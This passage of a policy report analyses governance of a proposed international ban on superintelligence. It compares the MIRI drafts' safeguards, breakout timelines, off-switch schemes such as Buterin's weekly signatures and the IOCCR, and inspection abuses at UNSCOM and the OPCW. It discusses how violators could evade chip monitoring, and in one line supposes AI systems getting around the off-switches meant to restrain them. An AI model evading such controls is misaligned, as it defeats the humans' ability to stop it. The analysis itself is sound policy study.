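reduction in the chance of catastrophe > chance of serious abuse × relative harm of abuse

where the relative harm is a fraction of the harm that the catastrophe would do.

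Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that the agreement would cut this to 2%, a reduction of 8 percentage points. Even if abuse were certain, the agreement would be worthwhile if the abuse did less than 8% as much harm as extinction. But if the abuse were as bad as extinction, as some people would say of a permanent world tyranny, its probability would have to be below 8%. Whether the agreement is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whether the world could recover from the abuse.

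The same arithmetic gives a value for safeguards. If abuse were a tenth as bad as extinction, and a court reduced the probability of abuse from 50% to 20%, the court would be worth having unless it raised the risk of extinction by more than 3 percentage points. Comparing the agreement with the race cannot show whether the court would add that much risk.

There are reasons to think the drafters are right about severity. The coups that Forethought describes depend on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and a successful halt would stop anyone from building the most capable systems of that kind. Anyone who misused the agency would still need inspectors, customs officers and troops, some of whom might refuse. But some harms, such as deaths in an air strike, are permanent, and decades of abuse can do great harm even if the abuse eventually ends.

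Scher and colleagues state their conclusion about these risks without estimating either side of the comparison. When they announced the November report, they promised follow-up posts on several objections, including "the threat of authoritarianism enabled by the agreement". They would answer their critics better by estimating how bad an agency's abuses could become and how long they might last than by making another comparison with the race.

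## The case that strong safeguards would make a ban unenforceable

The drafters' comparison with the race doesn't settle whether a court, an auditor or more votes would weaken enforcement. A defender of the November draft could argue that such safeguards would help people who cheat. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but one can assemble it from the drafters' remarks, a 1946 speech about atomic bombs and recent work on how quickly a country could break out of an AI ban.

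A single violation could be fatal, so an agency that catches almost every violation might still fail. A violator might need only days or months, and blocking or postponing the agency's response gives them some of that time. Making the agency explain its evidence also shows the next violator what to hide. An agency with strong safeguards might therefore treat everyone fairly but fail to prevent the catastrophe.

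### Baruch and the veto

The American financier Bernard Baruch made the classic case against a veto in June 1946, when he presented a US plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect and license the rest. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto the punishment of a violator. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic weapons: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

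His main reason was time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. "To delay may be to die," he said. His five punishable offences include interfering with the authority's work, but not misconduct by the authority's own staff. He did expect the authority's charter to limit its powers.

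In October, Baruch said that the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement with a veto (Ashburton Guardian, *United States' Stand*, 1946). The commission adopted his plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected to losing the veto and said that the plan violated the Charter. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have blocked a punishment it considered unjust, because it had only one ally among the twelve members.

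The plan never took effect, though the veto was probably not the only obstacle. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an archive collection on the Soviet response.

MIRI faced the same choice and kept a veto for the United States and China. By Baruch's standard, this protects the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is most responsive when few parties have to approve a change. Two governments can meet faster than fifteen, but either can block any decision. Baruch's argument therefore counts against the veto that the November draft gives the United States and China, and supports the draft only in denying a veto to everyone else.

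### How long a violator would need

Baruch assumed that no nation would start a war with only one bomb, so the world might survive a violation it discovered late. But Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence cannot be allowed to happen "even once". They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban on superintelligence would have to work better than that treaty did.

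The time available depends on what the violator already has. Scher and colleagues calculate how fast existing chips could reach the training limit, and suggest how long a country would need if the world had dismantled its chips and chip factories. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest data-centre construction so far at around four months. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between two rival countries. The weaker country starts six months behind and secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused.

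| What the violator has | What it still has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unmonitored H100s | Train a model to 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 unmonitored H100s | Train a model to 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.7 days |
| Chips, but no large data centre | Build one | About 4 months at the fastest |
| A paused AI programme six months behind the leader's | Catch up with the leader | 12 months at the start of the pause, 5.7 months two years later |
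| No AI chips or chip factories | Build both | Perhaps a decade or more |

The catch-up time falls because countries keep adding computing power during the pause. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 1.2 months two years later.

The danger is probably less immediate than the shortest times in the table make it look. Training a model to 10²⁴ FLOP would break the agreement, but companies passed that level many times before 2025 without building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services can probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The argument for speed is strongest for a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips whose owners have found an unusually efficient training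 method.

Such cases may become more common as algorithms improve, and a hearing short enough today might be too long in a few years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a policy stops working.

### The clock in the November draft

The draft's deadlines are tight: 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain, and 24 hours to open a site to a challenge inspection. An emergency change lapses after 30 days. The five days for an explanation are half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think even that may be too long. During the 24 hours before an inspection, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

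A government that waits for an explanation before it asks for an inspection could therefore need six days, plus the council's deliberations. If it asks for an inspection immediately, it waits only for the deliberations and the 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. A fast ruling also protects the accused, because a frightened government might otherwise bomb a data centre that inspectors would have found harmless.

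Suppose negotiators added a tribunal, and an accused state could suspend an inspection by appealing to it. If the tribunal took 30 days to rule, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 26 times the limit. A cluster of 1,000 could perform more than twice the limit. If the tribunal had to rule within 48 hours, the larger cluster could still exceed the limit, but the smaller one would reach only about a sixth of it.

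The tribunal could reduce the damage further by ordering the site to switch off its power during the appeal. A guilty owner would then gain very little, though an innocent one would lose two days of computing. Officials would also have to keep watching the exits to stop the owner from driving the chips away.

Gan estimates the cost of longer delays. Each country in the model pays for monitoring and resumes its own work if it catches the other cheating. Monitoring deters cheating only if

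*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

where *m* is the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, in findings per month. *C* is a country's payoff from cooperation, *T* its payoff from a successful secret advance, and *R* its payoff from an open race. The response window, *w*, is the time the violator needs to catch up minus the time the other country needs to respond. A delay shortens the window and so makes deterrence more expensive.

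With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383, and neither country will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. They can therefore sustain the agreement only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The window falls to that length after 18.9 months. The agreement becomes unsustainable after 14.8 months if responding takes one month, and after 10.9 months if it takes two.

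In this example, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, so a five-day hearing would shorten it by roughly three weeks. Cheaper monitoring could more than make up for that. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 25.4 months even with a two-month delay. The drafters could therefore allow a fair amount of due process if they also found cheaper ways to monitor chips.

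The model is less reassuring for anyone who thinks that one superintelligence would kill everybody, because its remedy for cheating is to rejoin the race, which would not help. In the model, deterrence is also sufficient even though an attempted secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that figure to 1% would take about 12 times as much monitoring. An agency that must prevent every such advance would have much less time for hearings.

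### What the evidence gives away

Apart from causing delays, safeguards that require the agency to publish its evidence could make violations harder to detect. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, so Scher and colleagues suggest checking other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, that could hide one. If the agency revealed that it had caught a violator through an electricity bill, the next one might divide the chips among smaller sites. A detailed account of a tip-off could identify the employee who gave it. Governments would also be reluctant to share satellite pictures or intercepted messages with an agency that might have to publish them.

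In their notes on protecting secrets, Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule" that intelligence services use. A service that receives information may not pass it on, sometimes even to oversight bodies, without the supplier's permission. The rule would protect sources, but it would also let an accuser decide what an auditor could see. A government that had exaggerated its evidence could use the same rule to hide the exaggeration.

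The inspected country also has secrets to protect. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that provides it. Gan's estimates leave out this risk. Strict limits on what inspectors may copy or pass on would reduce it, and might persuade more countries to let inspectors in.

Much of what a disclosure rule would reveal is already public. Scher and colleagues rate 11 methods of finding chips, from satellite images to sting operations, by the size of cluster each can detect. An agency that admitted using satellites would reveal little. It would need to protect details such as an informant's name or a sensor's exact capabilities, but judges with security clearance could examine those in a closed hearing.

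The agency could publish some of the best evidence of abuse without revealing any intelligence, such as how often it inspected each country, how long developers waited for approval and why it dismissed an inspector. Its reasons for lowering a limit are harder to publish. If it had discovered that someone could train dangerous models with far fewer chips, explaining this might help others do the same.

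### Two votes or fifteen

A simple calculation shows how the council's size and voting rule affect both kinds of mistake. Suppose each member has a 0.9 probability of supporting a justified action, such as inspecting a real secret cluster, and a 0.3 probability of supporting an unjustified one, such as an inspection meant to harass a competitor. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes at first that members decide independently.

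If each member votes yes with probability *p*, a two-member council that needs consensus acts with probability *p*². A majority of 15 means at least eight votes, so the larger council acts with probability

Σ C(15, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to *k* = 15

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 15. The later rows of the table drop the assumption that members judge each case independently on its merits.

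| Case | Two members, consensus | Fifteen members, majority |
|---|---|---|
| Justified action, independent votes | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| Unjustified action, independent votes | 9% | 5% |
| Justified action against a council member, which votes no | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| Unjustified action that benefits two members (0.9 each, 0.3 for any others) | 81% | 15% |
| Unjustified action that benefits every member (0.9 each) | 81% | Over 99.9% |
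| Unjustified action, with every member persuaded or not by the same report | 30% | 30% |

If votes are independent, the larger council makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The two-member council fails to approve almost one justified action in five, which is a poor record if a single violation could be fatal. More checks on a decision need not weaken enforcement, because a council of fifteen can outvote a mistaken member. Under a consensus rule, that member could block an inspection alone.

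The larger council would probably be slower. If it spent 24 hours seeking consensus before voting on an inspection, as the September draft requires for rule changes, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 0.86 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the meantime, slightly less than the limit. On these odds, a day's delay would be acceptable in return for approving nearly every justified inspection.

When the council decides by consensus, a member suspected of a violation can block action against itself. If China blocked an inspection of its own secret project, the United States could still attack the site, but it could not send inspectors to check its suspicion first. The accused member could stand aside, as judges do when they have an interest in a case, but on a council of two this would leave the accuser to decide alone. Recusal would work much better with more members, or with an outside panel for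 cases against council members.

The two powers' joint interests are the greater danger for other countries. If both would gain from closing laboratories in a third country, and each supports the measure with probability 0.9, the measure passes 81% of the time. The council of 15 passes it about 15% of the time if the other members judge it on its merits, but almost every time if all 15 would gain. Extra members therefore help only if some of them would lose from the abuse or have no stake in it.

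Extra votes also add little if every member relies on the same intelligence report. If the report persuades either all of them or none, a council of any size approves an unjustified action 30% of the time. A second team of analysts would then help more than 13 extra votes would.

### Which safeguards would slow enforcement

The conflict between safeguards and enforcement is real for prior checks on action against a suspected violation.

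- A veto for the accused or its allies. This can stop an inspection altogether.
- An appeal that suspends an inspection for weeks. A 48-hour limit and an order to switch off the chips would remove most of the cost.
- A court's approval for an emergency change to the limits. If someone had just published a much cheaper training method, even a few days could matter.
- Publication of the evidence before a search. The suspect could move the chips or look for the informant.

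These safeguards could also weaken deterrence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that countries should make clear in advance that they would use force against a determined violator, so that nobody miscalculates. A government that expected an ally's veto or a long appeal to hold up enforcement might risk violating the ban.

Other safeguards would take no time from an inspection or an emergency order.

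- Independent audits of past inspections, and dismissal or prosecution of corrupt inspectors.
- Compensation for a laboratory that inspectors wrongly closed.
- Legal protection for agency employees who report their colleagues.
- A ban on reissuing an emergency change after 30 days without the council's approval. The agency would already have had a month to make its case.
- An appeal against a refusal to approve a training run. The developer cannot start while it waits, so a long hearing costs the developer time and gives a violator none.
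- An appeal against a lower limit, with the chips switched off until the ruling. The Kenyan university could then challenge the change without running its machine.

Negotiators could therefore restore the September draft's appeal against slow approvals without restoring its rule that silence counts as approval. Under that rule, an overworked agency might approve a dangerous training run by accident.

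Later checks could still make officials too cautious. An inspector who might have to pay for a mistake could hesitate to close a suspicious site. The agency could reduce this problem by paying compensation itself and punishing inspectors only for dishonesty or gross negligence.

Some safeguards might even strengthen enforcement. Finke considers an agreement in which countries cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke expects violations to become more likely if the agreement leaves countries too little control over their own affairs. A government with no fair way to challenge an inspection might obstruct it.

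Protective Actions are the hardest case, because reviewing an air strike beforehand could take too long and a later review cannot undo it. Outside emergencies, however, the November draft expects governments to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force. Those measures usually take weeks or months, and a court could review the proposed strike during that time without delaying it.

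## The case for spreading the powers instead of guarding one agency

Courts, audits and appeals can restrain a powerful agency, but some people would rather not create one. If several states or institutions each hold part of the power to stop AI development, a corrupt director can do less damage, and restraining that director takes fewer rules. Proposals range from deterrence between rivals, with no agency, to chips that stop working unless three organisations agree to keep them on.

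### Sabotage as a check

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The system is modelled on nuclear deterrence, where each side holds back because it expects devastating retaliation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, summarises the expected methods as cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on the computing and energy supplies behind them. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reason to expect sabotage, which is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

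Deterrence by sabotage has no director to bribe and no inspectors to turn into spies. But the state that carries out the sabotage also decides whether its rival's project was a bid for dominance, and only states with skilled hackers or long-range missiles can take part. MIRI's drafts require an attacker to publish its reasons and face a review by the council. Under deterrence alone, a country that lost a harmless data centre could complain only to the attacker.

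### One store of computing, many off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 plan, combines this kind of deterrence with a new institution. Its International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would both develop and police advanced AI, much like the MAGIC consortium. Unlike MAGIC's members, IOCCR's member states could switch the machines off.

1. States found the IOCCR with an executive that can act quickly, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. Governments can constrain the executive on key decisions, and a parliament can dismiss it.
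2. The IOCCR gathers most of the world's frontier computing into a few secure sites. Research above a compute threshold may take place only under its supervision, and the threshold falls as algorithms improve.
3. The IOCCR monitors everything that the AI systems exchange with the outside world. Members share the resulting technology and use the systems for approved purposes.
4. If a member breaks the rules, the IOCCR cuts off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to general computing. Harsher penalties need more votes.
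5. Member states can also act without the IOCCR. About 30% of them, acting together, can switch off computing sites remotely. In extreme cases a single state may attack a site with missiles, so the sites are far from cities.
6. Once conditions are stable, the IOCCR becomes mainly a monitor. States regain more of the computing, under quotas that reflect population and need.

Several of these rules are meant to prevent tyranny by the IOCCR. It may use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences. Its leaders serve fixed terms, national authorities oversee its work, and a large minority of members can impose a pause even if the IOCCR opposes it. If someone captures the institution, the off-switches and missiles remain outside its control. Small countries would also gain a power they lack under MIRI's November draft. In a body of 40 members, Kenya and 11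 allies could shut down a project the United States and China both wanted to protect.

However, the plan spreads only the power to stop AI, and it concentrates the power to build AI far more than MIRI's drafts do. This kind of joint project alarms Forethought. The IOCCR would hold most of the advanced computing and the most capable systems, and the off-switches would restrain the IOCCR only as long as those systems could not get around them.

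Giving many states an off-switch also creates new dangers.

- Blackmail. Once hospitals and banks depend on a few computing sites, 12 members out of 40 could demand concessions for leaving them on.
- Theft. A hacker who wanted to trigger a shutdown could choose the 12 governments with the weakest security.
- Small beginnings. The plan allows for a first coalition as small as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. With three members, 30% is less than one state, so any of them could switch off the others.
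- Escalation. The plan's author doubts that a missile strike on a data centre would bring nuclear retaliation, partly because Ukraine's strikes inside Russia have not. One war is thin evidence for how the United States would respond to a French missile.

The 30% figure is only illustrative. A higher threshold would reduce the first two dangers, but it would also make it easier for a group of states to protect a dangerous project by refusing to act. A separate problem with the missiles is that the final check on the IOCCR would belong to the few countries that could carry out such a strike. The plan's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

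### Three signatures a week

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025), who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an off-switch for AI chips that nobody could aim at a particular country. Every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a secure component that needs fresh digital signatures each week from three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the chips would stop. The switch is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, while leaving consumer laptops alone.

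The signatures would be the same for every device, so the institutions could not approve one chip without approving them all. This would make it difficult to exempt armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He notes that governments usually exempt them from safety laws. MIRI's November draft, by contrast, allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that matter for national security, although Scher and colleagues concede that different treatment might look unfair.

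The Kenyan university with 12 chips would be much safer under Buterin's scheme than under the offline licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, because Buterin's signers couldn't stop the university without stopping everyone else too.

The number of signatures the chips need determines what a captured signer could do. "Captured" means that someone has gained control of a holder's decisions and wants to abuse them. The table compares Buterin's rule with a looser variant invented for this report and with two other arrangements.

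| Rule | One holder captured | Two holders captured |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin: chips need all three signatures | Can stop every chip, but cannot keep any running if another signer refuses | Gain nothing further; the third can still stop every chip |
| Variant: chips need any two of three signatures | Can do neither alone | Can stop every chip, or keep them all running against the third's wishes |
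| November draft: both council members must agree to disable chips | Can protect any country's chips, including its own | Can disable any country's chips |
| Multi-Sovereign plan: 12 of 40 members can switch off a site | Can do nothing alone | Still need ten more members |

No choice of numbers makes both abuse and paralysis difficult. If *k* out of *n* holders can switch chips off, *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent it by refusing, so each extra holder needed for a shutdown reduces the number needed to block it by one. Under Buterin's rule, one signer can stop the chips and it takes three to keep them running. In the 40-member body, 12 can switch off a site and 29 can keep it running.

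The November draft proposes a joint switch that neither power could use without the other. A mutual switch would let each power turn off the other's chips. Either could then punish a violation at once, but could also cripple the other by mistake or at the start of a war. Neither arrangement would give Kenya a switch of its own.

A shutdown under Buterin's rule would hit everyone, so a government with many data centres would be reluctant to corrupt a signer to cause one. A government with few chips would have less to lose. If it were at war with a country that relied heavily on AI, it might gain more than it lost by stopping all the chips in the world.

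Accidents are also a concern. Suppose that each signer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing any given week, because of a cyberattack or a budget crisis, for example. Three signers must produce 156 signatures a year, and the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%

If any two signatures were enough, the chance of an accidental shutdown would fall to about 1 in 6,400 a year, assuming independent failures. But two captured signers could then keep a dangerous project running. Accepting signatures a few days late would prevent many accidents but delay deliberate shutdowns. Even without that grace period, chips could run for up to a week after a signer decided to halt them, long enough for 10,000 H100s to perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's training limit.

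The protection also depends heavily on who the signers are, and Buterin does not name them. Three institutions that relied on the same two governments for money and appointments would offer little more protection than MIRI's council.

The signatures would not remove the need for inspectors either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist covert tampering by states would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could add controls to existing chips in one to two years if someone were already tracking those chips. Otherwise owners could hide their hardware or refuse the update. Buterin suggests random checks, which would require people with access to data centres. Like any other inspectors, those people could steal secrets or ignore violations.

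However, they would have fewer decisions to abuse, because nobody would approve training runs or decide which research to forbid. Buterin would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm AI does and keep the switch in reserve in case liability proves too weak. He regards both as temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what needs a supercomputer today. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that policymakers should build a "pause button" instead of slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

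### A narrow mandate

Founders can also limit an agency by giving it very little to do. A 2026 online debate about whether international law can prevent human extinction focused largely on whether powerful states would obey a treaty, but one participant was more concerned about what else the agency might do. That participant's earlier essay, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, accepts that a global body like the one MIRI proposes may be necessary to slow AI research, but argues that the more urgent the problem, the more strictly founders should confine the body to it.

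The essay begins with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which people choose among many small societies with different values and a world government's only task is to make sure that anyone can leave. The closest real example in the essay is the IAEA, which the author thinks has succeeded because it concentrates on nuclear matters. If activists used it to promote gay rights in Iran, the author argues, it would lose its credibility and Iran would be more likely to get the bomb. In the author's view, climate campaigners made a similar mistake when they tied carbon cuts to racial equality, which convinced sceptics that the cuts were a pretext for controlling the whole economy. The essay ends by proposing that anyone who wants a new central agency should show their sincerity by being willing to abolish an old one, such as the US Social Security Administration.

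A narrow mandate would help with one of the abuses described earlier, in which an agency gradually expands its powers. If an agency may deal only with AI chips, outsiders will notice when it starts to censor chatbots. A narrow mandate might also make the agency easier to accept for people who distrust central power.

But the essay's main historical example undermines the remedy. The essay criticizes the US federal government for outgrowing its original tasks under Franklin Roosevelt despite the Tenth Amendment, which limits the government to the powers listed in the Constitution. On that account, a written limit failed in a country with independent courts and regular elections. A limit in a treaty without a court would probably be even weaker.

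A narrow purpose can also require wide powers. Preventing superintelligence is a single task, but MIRI thinks it requires control over chips, factories, training and research. Inspectors could stay within this mandate and still close a poor country's laboratory while ignoring a rich one's. Alexander's imaginary government protects people by keeping them free to leave, whereas an AI ban works only if developers can't move somewhere it doesn't apply.

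The remedies in this section don't always fit together, either. The IOCCR would spread the off-switches, but it would also build AI, ration computing and distribute new technology, giving it one of the broadest mandates of any body proposed so far.

### What a coalition offers its weaker members

MIRI's move from an agency to what Abecassis describes as a defensive military coalition follows the same logic of keeping the central body small. The closest precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for this structure are the American–Soviet missile treaties, under which each side carried out its own obligations and let the other verify that it had.

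This arrangement does restrain the staff. A CTB official who invented evidence against a company would have to deceive two rival intelligence services, each with its own sources. The arrangement also restrains each power, because the other is watching and can refuse consent.

The missile treaties were between two countries that could each monitor and threaten the other. Most members of an AI coalition could do neither. The November draft lets every party use its own satellites and other surveillance to verify compliance, and forbids the others to interfere. This right is formally equal, but few governments could find a hidden data centre on another continent. The CTB's unfiltered information goes only to the United States and China, so a smaller member would have to trust much of what they said about its neighbours.

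Taiwan would be the most exposed. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could hardly sign as a state because China claims it as part of its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan has not joined that treaty but says it will observe it, and an agreement with the United States and the IAEA allows inspections there. For AI, Taiwan would likewise declare itself bound and accept routine and challenge inspections.

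Taiwan would not be a party, so it could not use the complaints procedure. Yet the council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, and therefore how much Taiwan's leading industry could sell. China would have a vote on that limit, but Taiwan would not. The United States could protect Taiwan by vetoing a limit, but Taiwan would have no way to contest one that the United States and China both supported.

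Ukraine's experience shows that such protection can fail. In 1994 it gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Belonging to an international forum did not protect Ukraine either, since it was a member of the United Nations throughout. But most disputes over AI chips would involve much lower stakes than an invasion, and a powerful government might accept a ruling against it on a factory quota or a laboratory closure to keep the agreement intact.

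Designers could give weaker countries such a forum without creating a stronger agency. The Multi-Sovereign plan lets a minority of members switch off a data centre. That minority could instead have the right to refer any council decision to an independent panel, which would see the evidence and publish its findings. Twelve members acting out of spite could then force an unnecessary hearing, which would do far less harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

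## Whether existing international bodies have abused such powers

A court or an independent panel matters more if someone is likely to misuse the agency. No international body has controlled AI, but three have sent inspectors into countries' most sensitive sites. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for forbidden weapons in the 1990s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and the IAEA has checked nuclear material for more than 60 years. The United States used UNSCOM's inspections to gather intelligence for itself, and later led a campaign that removed the head of the OPCW. Iran accuses the IAEA of helping its enemies. The IAEA denies this.

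### Eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid much of this, and UNSCOM's inspectors needed intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, to find it. By June 1992 they were running out of leads, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

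The eavesdropping seems to have begun with the inspectors. Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners that could pick up the radio and mobile-phone traffic of Iraqi security units, Time reported. Inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks. In 1996 and 1997 the recordings were carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, worried that Iraqi guards would catch someone wearing the equipment. Ritter said that the United States then "bullied their way in and took it over", and that UNSCOM had received no briefing on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. Butler denied giving up control, The Boston Globe reported.

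American officials admitted part of this in January 1999, after newspapers broke the story using sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they confirmed that the United States had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, given Butler and his American deputy the intercepts relevant to disarmament, and kept the rest. The officials said that UN resolutions called for such help, and blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, Lippman and Goshko (1999) report that the officials described the extra intelligence as a by-product of the inspectors' mission.

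This defence has some force, since eavesdropping to find hidden missiles would also pick up the bodyguards' conversations. But the newspapers also reported that the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998, which was not part of UNSCOM's job.

Another operation would be much harder to defend, though the evidence for it is thinner. In March 1999 The Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that US intelligence had rigged the system that sent pictures from cameras at Iraqi sites to UNSCOM's Baghdad office. The American technicians who installed it in 1996 had hidden antennas inside to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. According to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this differed from the operation that officials had admitted because UNSCOM did not know about it and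 the messages had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor all denied knowing about it, and the White House refused to comment directly. Ritter went further, suggesting that a team with nine CIA officials might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996, but he did not prove everything he alleged, according to CBS News.

This came out through leaks and a disillusioned inspector, not through an auditor or court, about three years after the eavesdropping began. The Security Council then asked a panel to review the whole inspection effort. Although 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, the panel recommended real changes. It wanted the UN to employ its own inspectors wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments. It also wanted the relationship with intelligence services to be "one-way only", as quoted by the Acronym Institute,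 so that governments could tell inspectors where to look but would get nothing back.

MIRI's November draft would require the CTB's staff to share intelligence with the United States as an ordinary duty, an arrangement like the one that discredited UNSCOM. China would also receive the intelligence.

Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the January 1999 reports, so the scandal did not cause the breakdown. But it made UNSCOM's return much less likely. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, with France, Russia and China abstaining, according to the Washington Institute. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

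### The removal of José Bustani

The United States campaigned openly against José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2000, the OPCW's members renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002, the United States asked him to resign, and it later published complaints about his financial management, his lack of transparency and the damage to staff morale. Bustani has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons ban, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war.

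An American no-confidence motion failed in the Executive Council in March. It received 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, well short of the two-thirds of all members it needed. The United States then called for a special session of the conference of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the states taking part voted for the dismissal. Bustani said that the United States, a major funder, had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Grant and Keohane list control of the budget among the ways to hold an organisation to account, but if Bustani was right, one member used that control to remove an official whom the others had recently reappointed.

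Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction, and that a Director-General was not a staff member. The judges rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003). They noted that the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the Director-General and the inspectors from taking instructions from any government, and reasoned that this independence would mean little if members could dismiss the organisation's head whenever they liked. They said grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not had.

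The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of the term, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury, which he meant to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. The award was a fairly good remedy for a wronged employee, but it did much less for the organisation. The ruling came almost 15 months after the dismissal, Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW paid the damages, not the government that had led the campaign.

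Bustani alleged that the United States had abused its power, but the judges did not decide this because they had already found his dismissal unlawful on other grounds, so the allegation remains open to argument. A defender could say that member states must be able to remove a manager they no longer trust. A legal commentary, *Casenote*, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee, and treats court review of decisions by an organisation's political organs as unsettled.

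Both MIRI drafts include a recall power with no stated grounds and no hearing, which is close to the unlimited discretion that the judges condemned. However, the November draft would have stopped this campaign unless China had joined it. An AI agency could also give its staff access to a tribunal without a treaty article. The OPCW accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction in a letter of July 1997 and wrote the right of appeal into its staff regulations, so the lack of such a clause in a draft treaty is weak evidence that staff would never have that right.

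### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

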